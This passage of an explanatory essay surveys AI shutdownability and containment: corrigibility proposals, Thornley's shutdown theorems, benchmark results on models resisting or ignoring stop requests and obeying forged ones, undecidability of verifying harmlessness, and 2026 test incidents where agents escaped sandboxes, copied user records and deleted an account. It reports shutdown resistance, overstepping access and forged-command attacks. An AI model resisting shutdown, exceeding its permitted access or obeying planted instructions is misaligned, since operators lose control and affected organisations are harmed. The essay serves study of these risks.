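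One proposal is a scoring rule that gives the agent nothing to gain from causing or preventing its own shutdown. Suppose the agent earns points for its task until somebody presses the shutdown button, and then earns points for stopping. If it expects 10 points from the task and only 4 from stopping, it has a reason to prevent the press. If stopping is worth 20, it has a reason to get the button pressed, and might do deliberate harm to alarm its programmers into pressing it. Only a value of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and that value would not stay correct for long, since an agent that won a lottery, for example, might then expect 1,000 points from carrying on.

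Utility indifference, a technique due to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, keeps the two sides equal by recalculating. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives its points for stopping plus a correction:

correction = expected task points if the button stays unpressed − expected stopping points if somebody presses it.

In the example, the correction is 10 − 4 = 6, which raises the total for stopping to 10. After the lottery win, the correction is 996 and the total is 1,000. The agent therefore never gains by changing the chance of a press. It also stops when somebody presses the button, because the correction is fixed by then and stopping earns more than not stopping.

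Soares and colleagues show that this still goes wrong. An agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site could, with slightly more work, make the machines obey the shutdown button too. It won't make even that small effort, because the correction makes up for any points for stopping that it loses. The button would then stop the agent but not the machines, which violates the fourth condition.

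The other, stranger flaw is that the agent behaves as if committing to shut down after bad news could prevent the bad news. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected task points with the button unpressed would be 10, and the correction would give the agent the same 10 for being shut down. The agent therefore builds the arm, since doing so raises its expected score from 5 to 10. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

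Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that nobody had a solution, even to this small part of corrigibility.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that the difficulty is more general and that a cleverer scoring rule may not avoid it. The theorems apply to any agent whose choices meet certain conditions, most of which look harmless. The harmless-looking conditions include that the agent's preferences are not circular and that it would rather have a higher chance of an outcome it prefers.

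The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. The agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what will happen with the button unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers what will happen with the button pressed. It will reliably leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

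According to the second theorem, a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. It may run for a short or a long time, and in either case it may discover from 0 to 5 facts. That gives six short "lives", six long ones, and 36 ways of pairing a short life with a long one. Among lives of the same length, the agent prefers more facts to fewer. If it also either ranks any two lives or treats them as exactly equal, each short life can tie with at most one long life, so at most six of the 36 pairs are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has some reason to interfere with the button.

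Interfering with the button takes time and resources, which might deter the agent. The third theorem suggests that this deterrent is unreliable. A useful agent must be somewhat patient, meaning it sometimes accepts less now to get more later. Thornley shows that such an agent will also, in some cases, accept less now to manipulate the button later, and that the more patient it is, the more it will give up to do so.

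The remaining way around the theorems is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button for its own sake, which would break one of their conditions. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident such training had worked. Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an agent resists shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying its user. The agent would have to learn this complicated human distinction and apply it in situations its trainers never thought of.

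Thorstad doubts that the theorems show any great danger, and he uses a dog as an example. Left to himself, the dog prefers to eat something foul he has found on the pavement, but when told to drop it, he prefers to drop it. He doesn't always obey, but he is not a serious danger to Thorstad. Thornley's agent compares futures before anyone has asked it to stop. An actual request is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that gives some weight to people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying and disobeying.

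Thorstad makes a related objection to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem that shutdown avoidance is likely in some unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. By the same logic, someone who had learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one, but real systems generalise much better.

The disagreement is about how much concern for people's wishes developers can count on. Thorstad is right that full alignment isn't needed, since a modest concern would be enough to make an agent stop when people warn it of a catastrophe. But the theorems show that greater competence alone does not make an agent easier to stop. Training therefore has to supply the concern, and developers have no dependable way to check that it has.

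### An agent with no stake in how long it runs

Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that the agent can rank any two lives. People often have options they can't rank. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still pick at random when the mint has chocolate chips, even though they always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

Thornley proposes training an agent to prefer one of its possible lives to another only when both are the same length. It would have no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they were. The proposal is called POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

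To see how it works, take an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can allow a shutdown, or it can resist at the cost of one paperclip:

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing it. A POST agent ignores the chances of early and late shutdown and compares the choices separately for each. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it comes early, and 3 instead of 2 if it comes late. Allowing is better in both cases, so the agent allows it, even though its goal is still only paperclips. For this reason, Thornley calls the proposal a third line of defence, for use when developers have tried and failed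 both to align the agent fully and to train it to be averse to resisting.

The training method gives an agent less reward if it keeps choosing to run for the same length of time. The agent cannot observe or remember the lengths it chose before, so the best it can do is vary them at random. The method worked on simple agents in small grid worlds, and *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* continues that work.

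Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between different lengths would not also resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Each option leaves some chance of every length, as in the table, so the agent can still compare options length by length. Someone might exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences by offering it a series of trades that left it worse off, which would give it a reason to fill the gaps. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

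The result depends on resistance leaving the agent with less of what it values. If resisting had not reduced the number of paperclips in the example, the two choices would have tied at each length, and the argument would not have ruled out resistance.

Thorstad's main complaint is that POST agents are less useful. In one of the grid worlds, an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. An ordinary agent learns to press it so that it can reach a second coin. A POST agent presses it only some of the time, and would press it no more often if the extra time were worth a thousand coins. Thorstad calls this loss of usefulness a "safety tax". He compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay income tax because they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail, forgetting that paying affects whether they go to jail.

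Thornley considers similar cases and answers that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers freedom to jail, whereas a POST agent has no preference between a long life and a short one. This is a good defence of the agent's consistency, but it is less help to the agent's owner, who may well have such a preference. For example, if a flat battery counted as a shutdown, a POST delivery robot would not go out of its way to recharge. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches. It treats shutdown as a game between a human and an assistant, and argues that the assistant needs both uncertainty and gaps in its preferences.

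### What shutdown tests have found

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Researchers disagree about whether this reflects something like self-preservation or only unclear instructions, since the models also had a task to finish.

Thorstad reviews the most comprehensive of these studies, in which Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the instructions told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

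A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by clarifying what compliance required. The resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that was trying to survive should have resisted more, so this is good evidence that unclear instructions caused the resistance. The finding is less comforting for operators, who may well give unclear instructions in an emergency.

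In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of AI agents working on programming tasks. They removed one important source of ambiguity by giving the model a way to check that the request came from an authorised operator. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, making 63,000 trials in total. They counted a model as failing to comply if it refused, asked for a delay or carried on working.

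Overall the models failed in 0.8% of trials on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% on any of the three. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests in which models had no way to check requests, and others in which they planted forged requests in material that the models were reading. These are the results for the set of tasks with the most failures:

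| Model | Failed to stop, with a way to check | Failed to stop, with no way to check | Forged requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

When they couldn't check whether a stop request was genuine, most of the models tended either to obey forgeries or to ignore genuine requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the genuine requests but also most of the forged ones, so an outsider could easily have stopped its work. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the forgeries but also almost a quarter of the genuine requests. Giving agents a way to authenticate stop commands takes little effort and is a large improvement for most of these models.

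The models' explanations give some support to the unclear-instructions view. In the tests with a way to check the request, the model complained that it looked suspicious in 39% of the failures on this set. Kimi K3, told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, took this as a reason to hurry and finish. In the developers' sessions, though, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the request and confirmed that it was genuine. Some of these may have been slips, since in nearly a fifth of all failures in those sessions the model agreed to stop but selected the option for postponing. The most common explanation in those sessions, at 26%, was that the task came first. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its behaviour.

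Self-preservation and unclear instructions may not be the only explanations for a model resisting shutdown. Omohundro's chess robot would resist shutdown without valuing survival, and a model that ignores a confirmed shutdown request to finish its work does something similar on a small scale. The best models rarely do this, and an operator whose first request fails can send another.

The tests cover only part of the problem. A model that talked its operator out of ever sending a stop request would get a perfect score. The tests also used goals the model had just been given, and a goal acquired by accident in training might give it stronger reasons to resist. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models judged the benchmark transcripts, on average, at least 95% likely to come from a test. They gave the developers' sessions 79%, about the same as the 81% they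 gave transcripts of real use, so the developers' sessions are the more believable evidence.

### When pressing the switch is not enough

A stop request works only if the agent obeys it. Operators who control every machine a system runs on can instead cut its power, which stops it whatever its goals are, provided they notice the problem in time.

The people who would have to shut down an AI system may not get much warning. When Biyani and colleagues gave models no way to check requests, in 77% of the failures the model silently carried on with its task. In a larger emergency, it may not even be clear that an AI system is responsible. In *Infinite Potential*, the US research organisation RAND describes an exercise it ran in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who or what was behind the attack.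 If officials can't tell whether a runaway system or a foreign government is responsible, they don't know whose computers to switch off.

If an AI system has copied itself to machines its operators don't control, switching off the original leaves the copies running. An escape therefore defeats the container and removes most of the shutdown switch's value at the same time. Because of this common-cause failure, the switch is not an independent layer of defence.

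Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer can't recall a published model, and everyone who runs it has a separate shutdown switch. Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the most failures in Biyani and colleagues' tests, is one of these open-weight models.

Even if a shutdown switch works, using it may do too much harm. Soares and colleagues ask what "shut down" should mean for a system partway through constructing a building. Dropping control of the heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if the system first has to take down what it has built, parts of it must keep running for days. A system that schedules a hospital's operations or runs a payment network raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because stopping it is certain to do immediate harm, while the harm from letting it run is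 only possible.

Suppose shutting down such a service costs 1 unit and the disaster it might prevent would cost 1,000. Shutting down is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. But if the company running the service would bear only 10 units of the disaster's cost, it has an incentive to wait until the chance is above 10%. Keeping staff and older systems ready to take over would make a shutdown cheaper, but the company would have to pay for them every year, even when nothing went wrong.

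If a rogue system had already spread around the world, governments would need something much larger than an off switch. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary study for RAND, considers three measures, chosen because a country could in principle take them quickly and on its own: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a wide area; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised "tool AI" deployed against the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none of them was reliable and that all carried great uncertainty, severe collateral damage and serious practical obstacles. The pulse and the internet shutdown would also cut off services people would need in the emergency. Tool AI might do less damage, but governments would have to give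 it wide access to other people's computers and trust that they could switch it off afterwards.

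## Whether a system can be proved harmless before it is released

A developer who could prove a system harmless before releasing it would have much less need for containment and shutdown switches. Tests can't prove this, because a system may behave well in every situation its developers tried and badly in one they didn't. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can settle, for every program, questions about everything it will ever do. In 2021 a group of them applied this result to superintelligence. Their theorem doesn't prove that nobody can ever make advanced AI safe, though it is easy to misread it that way.

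### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten and stops will finish, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number won't. It is much harder to tell what happens with a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, proposed in 1742 and still unsettled, is false. Running the program for a million steps can't show that it runs forever, because it might stop at the next step.

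The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Suppose one did, and call it the predictor. A programmer could then write a program that gives its own code to the predictor and does the opposite of the prediction. The program would loop forever if the predictor said it would stop, and stop if the predictor said it would run forever. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no predictor can be right about every program.

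A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every possible input. The halting problem, which is the question of whether a given program eventually stops, is undecidable, but it can still be answered for some programs. For example, a program that only counts down from ten to zero clearly stops.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would print "hello". To find out whether a program X stops, a programmer could write a new program that runs X with its output hidden and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" only if X stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of how a program is written, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines,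 which is easy to check.

### The proof about superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, represent a superintelligence as a program *R*. Its input *D* is the state of the world, and its output determines how it acts on the world. They define two functions:

- Harm(*R*, *D*) returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm humans, and FALSE if it would not.
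- Control(*R*, *D*) disables *R* if Harm returns TRUE, and otherwise allows it to run.

Control depends entirely on Harm, so the proof is about Harm. It uses a specially built program called HaltHarm, which takes any program *T* and an input *I* for it. HaltHarm has two lines:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a program that harms humans and takes a finite time.

The argument then goes as follows:

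1. Suppose that Harm always gives the right answer, for every program and every input.
2. Then it gives the right answer for HaltHarm with the input (*T*, *I*).
3. Running *T* harms nobody, because *T* is isolated from the outside world. Any harm must come from HarmHumans().
4. The computer reaches HarmHumans() only if *T* stops. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never gets past its first line and never does any harm.
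5. So Harm returns TRUE for HaltHarm exactly when *T* stops on input *I*.
6. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no such Harm exists.

This is Rice's argument with harm in place of "hello". So far it shows only that no checker can judge every program. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that *R* can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. They also assume that the world can present *R* with any input such a machine could take, and that *R*'s language includes HarmHumans(). Predicting whether the superintelligence will do harm then includes predicting what every possible program will do. Their corollary is that the containment problem is incomputable, so no single algorithm can solve every instance of it.

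"Containment" has an unusual meaning here, which requires stopping *R* whenever it would do harm and letting it run whenever it wouldn't. A developer who never switches the system on prevents all harm without predicting anything, but fails the second requirement. A sandbox that blocks all email doesn't need to predict anything either, because it blocks harmless messages along with harmful ones. The theorem is therefore about perfect prediction and leaves open whether a sandbox or an air gap would hold, so the paper's title claims much more than its proof establishes.

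Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that approximate checks remain possible. They point out that verifying source code is incomputable too, yet people have made progress on it by accepting approximate answers. At best, they write, a check for harm would have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They add that people run billions of programs on their phones and computers without a formal guarantee of absolute safety, confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

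How worrying a small error rate is depends partly on how much remaining risk is acceptable and partly on the kind of error. A checker can pass a harmful program or refuse a harmless one. The theorem does not rule out a cautious checker that refuses every program it cannot settle and so makes only the second mistake. Its errors would not cause disasters, though it would be annoying to use, and perhaps useless if it refused nearly everything.

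### The Cambridge reply

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied the month after the paper appeared, partly because of how the press had covered it. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers verify particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable, and researchers have even proved that an operating system is correctly implemented. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

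Engineers can also write programs so that they are easier to check. CSER argues that this undercuts the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program, since developers could in principle build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Even a system that could run any program would mostly run those that helped with its task, just as a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program but has reasons for choosing particular calculations.

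The reply is right about the logic, and that is enough to refute the claim that safe AI is mathematically impossible. Its engineering advice is less useful now because developers routinely build agents that write and run programs, which brings real systems closer to the assumption made by Alfonseca and colleagues. An agent repairing a website still runs programs that suit the job, but its developer can't list them in advance.

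Also, people wrote the verified programs in the reply line by line, whereas a large AI model gets most of its behaviour from training, which produces billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Advice to write a program so that it can be checked is useful at the start of a project, but not much help to someone who already has a trained model. CSER acknowledges part of this difficulty, saying that complex programs can still have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

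### Busy beavers as a test case

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of prediction with "busy beavers", which are very small programs that run for a very long time. Each is a Turing machine, an imaginary device that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a table of rules. The standard version uses two symbols, and the number of "states" sets the size of the table. *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a machine with *n* states can take on a blank tape before it stops, not counting machines that never stop.

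Knowing *S*(5) would solve the halting problem for five-state machines that start on a blank tape, because any such machine still running after *S*(5) steps will never stop. No algorithm can compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*, since such an algorithm would solve the halting problem for machines of every size.

In 2021 mathematicians knew only the first four busy beaver values, 1, 6, 21 and 107. Each is the most steps that a Turing machine with a given number of states can take from a blank tape before halting. The five-state record, set in 1989, was 47,176,870 steps, but for about 40 machines nobody had yet proved that they ran forever. The specialist Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this record was the maximum. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that if such tiny machines were this hard to judge, a superintelligence would be harder.

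An online collaboration proved the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. Hundreds of people contributed, most without academic posts (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*). The final proof covers 181,385,789 machines. Since no method works for all machines, the collaborators wrote many "deciders", each of which determines whether the machines in a large family halt. Thirteen machines could not be handled by any decider and needed individual proofs. One of these enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, so nobody could have found the loop by watching it run. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. A proof assistant, software that checks every step of an argument, verified the whole result.

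This is good evidence for CSER's main point, that particular cases can be solved by particular methods even when no general method exists and experts have given up hope. It fits less well with CSER's further claim that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Nobody designed the 13 difficult machines, which were found in a search through all the small machines. People eventually settled them, but very complicated behaviour can evidently arise by accident, though it did so in only 13 of 181 million cases.

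The problem is much harder with six states. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists it as unsolved, and solving it would require solving a problem like the Collatz conjecture, an open question about repeating a simple arithmetic rule. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that the numbers involved are too large for anyone to physically write out in standard notation.

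Yet a machine's size alone doesn't make its behavior impossible to prove. Researchers had built a 744-state machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture connected with the prime numbers, is false. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI system Claude, so the machine never stops. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the computer-checkable proof ran to 17 million lines and had passed several independent checks. An attempt at a readable version exceeded 250,000 pages. This is encouraging for AI safety because it shows that proof checking still works on arguments far too long for anyone to read.

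There are also cases that the usual methods can never settle. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, on which mathematicians base most of their work. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the axioms can't be used to prove that it does. As Blanchard and colleagues explain, this means the value of *S*(748) can't be proved from those axioms.

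The comparison with superintelligence is still misleading in one respect, because a developer has to prove only one system harmless and can choose which one to build. To find *S*(5), the collaborators had to determine whether every five-state machine halts, including the hardest cases. A program with a million lines that each print a fixed word is far larger than the five-state busy beaver but far easier to predict.

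### Whether an agent will always accept correction

Corrigibility is no easier to check than harmlessness in general, at least for arbitrary agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) considers agents that an attacker may have altered in any way and that run for an unlimited time. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such agent and environment, whether there is any chance that the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof is much the same as for HaltHarm. An altered agent could idle while it runs some program and misbehave only if the program stops.

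Nayebi also proves that current proposals for AI-assisted oversight, such as having two AI systems debate each other in front of a judge, do not remove the obstacle. The practical options are to restrict the kinds of agent developers may build, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on several layers of detection and response. Nayebi doubts that people will restrict the agents and concentrates on the other two options.

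A time limit makes the problem much easier. To check whether an agent will misbehave within a set number of steps, a developer can simulate it for that many steps, and Nayebi shows that this is fast. The check can also protect the developer's secrets, since an inspector needs to learn only the result, "safe" or "unsafe".

The formal definition of "safe" requires zero probability of misbehaviour within the time limit, but the check in the appendix samples runs and reports "SAFE" if the estimated failure rate is below one in four. An agent that disabled its shutdown switch in one run out of ten would normally pass. A stricter threshold would help, but if an agent behaves partly at random, no number of clean runs can show that its failure rate is exactly zero. The check also gives no information about behaviour after the time limit.

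Nayebi also proposes designing an agent to be corrigible from the start. It would have five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. If training gets each goal nearly right and the agent plans nearly perfectly, the theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation. But that limit rises quickly as the task gets longer. If the agent gives each round half the weight of the one before, the limit for 20 rounds is about a million times the limit for one, so the training errors would have to be tiny for the guarantee to be of much use.

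### Systems that change themselves

If an AI system learns or rewrites its own code, a proof that today's version is safe may not apply to tomorrow's. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, studies systems that can carry out any computation and that change from one version to the next by a fixed rule. If the rule makes at least one safe system unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every system whether its next version will keep its safety status (safe or unsafe). Rice's theorem applies again here because keeping that status is also a property of the system's behaviour.

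Even for systems that stay the same, Gumbau Mezquita argues, no checker can be infallible, certify every safe system and work quickly all at once. In 2025, Melo and colleagues had proposed avoiding undecidability by building only finite machines that are certain to stop. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that a developer can in principle check any one finite system by exhaustive search, but proves that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite systems. Searching even one system exhaustively may also take too long to be practical. Chess, for example, is finite, but it has some 10<sup>44</sup> positions, too many for any computer to go through.

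A developer could still stop the system after each change and recheck it before restarting it. If the system keeps running during the check, it acts without a certificate until the check is finished. A developer could also limit the changes the system may make, or require it to supply a proof of safety before it acts. Each option gives up some generality, speed or certainty.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow systems, whose behavior has stopped changing, can be permanently certified. That goes further than the theorem. A translation program could add one word to its dictionary every day and be able to do nothing except print translations. It would never stop changing, but a short argument would show that it will never delete a file. The theorem rules out any single method that works for all self-modifying systems, but a developer may need only an argument about one system.

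A similar objection applies to the paper's argument about supervision. Gumbau Mezquita claims that only another general AI could adequately supervise a general AI, and that this supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This may well be true if the supervisor has to work out for itself what the first system will do. But if the first system must supply a proof that its actions are safe, the supervisor can be a simple proof checker, as it could be for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The system then can't take safe actions for which it has no manageable proof, as Gumbau Mezquita notes.

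### A gatekeeper for programs that AI writes

The most detailed of the new results concerns a situation that developers already face. An AI assistant writes a program, and a gatekeeper, here a piece of software, has to decide from the code whether the program may run. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, assumes that the program can be in any fully general language, that it has no time limit, and that the gatekeeper must back each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The paper considers three rules. The table shows whether such evidence can always establish that a program breaks a rule or keeps it:

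| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, within a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |

If a program performs the forbidden operation, an observer will eventually see it, but a run without a violation never proves that the next step will be safe. Leaks of secrets are harder to detect, because the length of a report may depend on the secret, and an observer can't tell whether a silent program has finished or is only slow. Watching also can't settle whether a program will always answer eventually, since it may fail the next customer after serving every one so far, or may still answer a customer it has kept waiting.

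Pérez-Acle also shows that, for any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, one can build a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A certificate would therefore make the program unsafe, so the rulebook never issues one and the program never performs the operation. Writing a longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem, because the same method produces a new program only slightly longer than that rulebook. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a measure of complexity to reach the related conclusion that any fixed checker that makes no false certifications will be unable to certify some compliant systems above a certain complexity.

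Perfectly checking a program becomes possible if its running time is limited, but it can still be slow. A program can include a copy of the checker, run it on its own code, and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. Any checker that is always right must therefore take, on some programs, about as long as running the program in a sandbox for the whole time allowed and watching what it does. The fact that real computers are finite doesn't help much, because a program with only 300 bits of memory can pass through 2<sup>300</sup> configurations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

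Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. A test that watched each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the longest unsafe programs. With 32 steps it missed 0.2%, and with 128 or more it missed none. But when Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers, each against programs written to defeat it at eight different time limits, seven were wrong every time. The exception was the checker that ran each program for the whole time, which was always right.

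Random programs are a poor stand-in for the code an AI assistant writes, which is longer and has a purpose. Still, undecidability may hardly ever be a problem for a developer whose system is merely careless. A capable system that was trying to get a harmful program past a checker, however, could deliberately write code that the checker can't decide.

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program, however. Pérez-Acle proves that it can guarantee to admit every program it must admit and refuse every program it must refuse exactly when there is a list it can check that includes all of the first group and none of the second. Pérez-Acle also points to mechanisms in everyday use. The software that screens small additions to the core of an operating system admits only those it can prove safe. Under proof-carrying code, which Hasan also favours, each program arrives with its own proof. Other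 gatekeepers block a forbidden operation when a program attempts it, without trying to predict the attempt.

### From "no universal checker" to "no safe system"

Each theorem shows that, for every checker, there is some program that the checker gets wrong or can't settle. Showing that no advanced AI system can be safe would require a proof about every such system, and none of these papers gives one. The program that Pérez-Acle's rulebooks miss is in fact safe. Nor do the theorems show that any particular AI system is impossible to verify. For a single program, the question "will it ever do harm?" has a fixed answer, so either an algorithm that always answers yes or one that always answers no is correct. The difficulty is finding out which, and a developer can't infer from undecidability across all programs how hard that will be for one program.

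Two other obstacles seem more serious in practice. The first is that a proof needs an exact definition of harm. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, harm comes from a single instruction, HarmHumans(), and Pérez-Acle acknowledges that a forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". Real systems have no such instruction, and the same operation, such as a bank transfer, can pay a nurse's wages or buy a weapon. A proof that a system will never cause harm would need a mathematical model of the people and institutions it affects, and would be only as reliable as that model.

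Nobody yet knows how to turn the numbers inside a large trained model into an argument about everything it might do. This could change, perhaps with help from AI systems that can produce proofs of 17 million lines, but no theorem shows that it will.

A developer may do better to prove something about a model's container than about the model itself. Suppose the software that carries out the model's requests has no instruction for sending email. A proof of that would hold whatever the model requested and however capable it was, so nobody would need to understand the model. It would also be a proof about code that people wrote, and verification has succeeded on such code. But the proof would not cover the chips, the permissions that staff grant or how people use the model's answers.

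A regulator could also require developers to prove that a system is harmless before they release it. Computability theory allows such a rule, and the rule would never admit a harmful system if its definition of harm was right. Today it would probably keep every large model off the market, including any that are harmless.

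## What the test incidents of 2026 show about containment in practice

Nobody can yet prove a large model harmless, so developers rely on containers to test new models safely. Several of these containers failed in 2026. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published a great deal about its own containment failures, all of which happened during "capture the flag" exercises. In these exercises, a developer hides a piece of information, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and find it. Developers use them to learn how dangerous a model's hacking skills are before the public can use the model.

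METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's disclosure of the incident prompted Anthropic to start checking its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. By the time Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

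In August, while gathering records for outside investigators, staff found a set of runs that the first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and, Anthropic reports, no others of similar severity.

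The January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Even at that rate, a developer who does enough runs can expect more incidents. But the true rate could be much higher, because many of the runs may have had no working connection, and those runs can't show what a model would do with one.

### The four incidents

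All four tests came from one outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. An Irregular spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), said the company's own investigation was still under way.

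Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the seven runs. It failed to get the flag from its assigned target, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It treated the company as part of the exercise and copied user records. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account.

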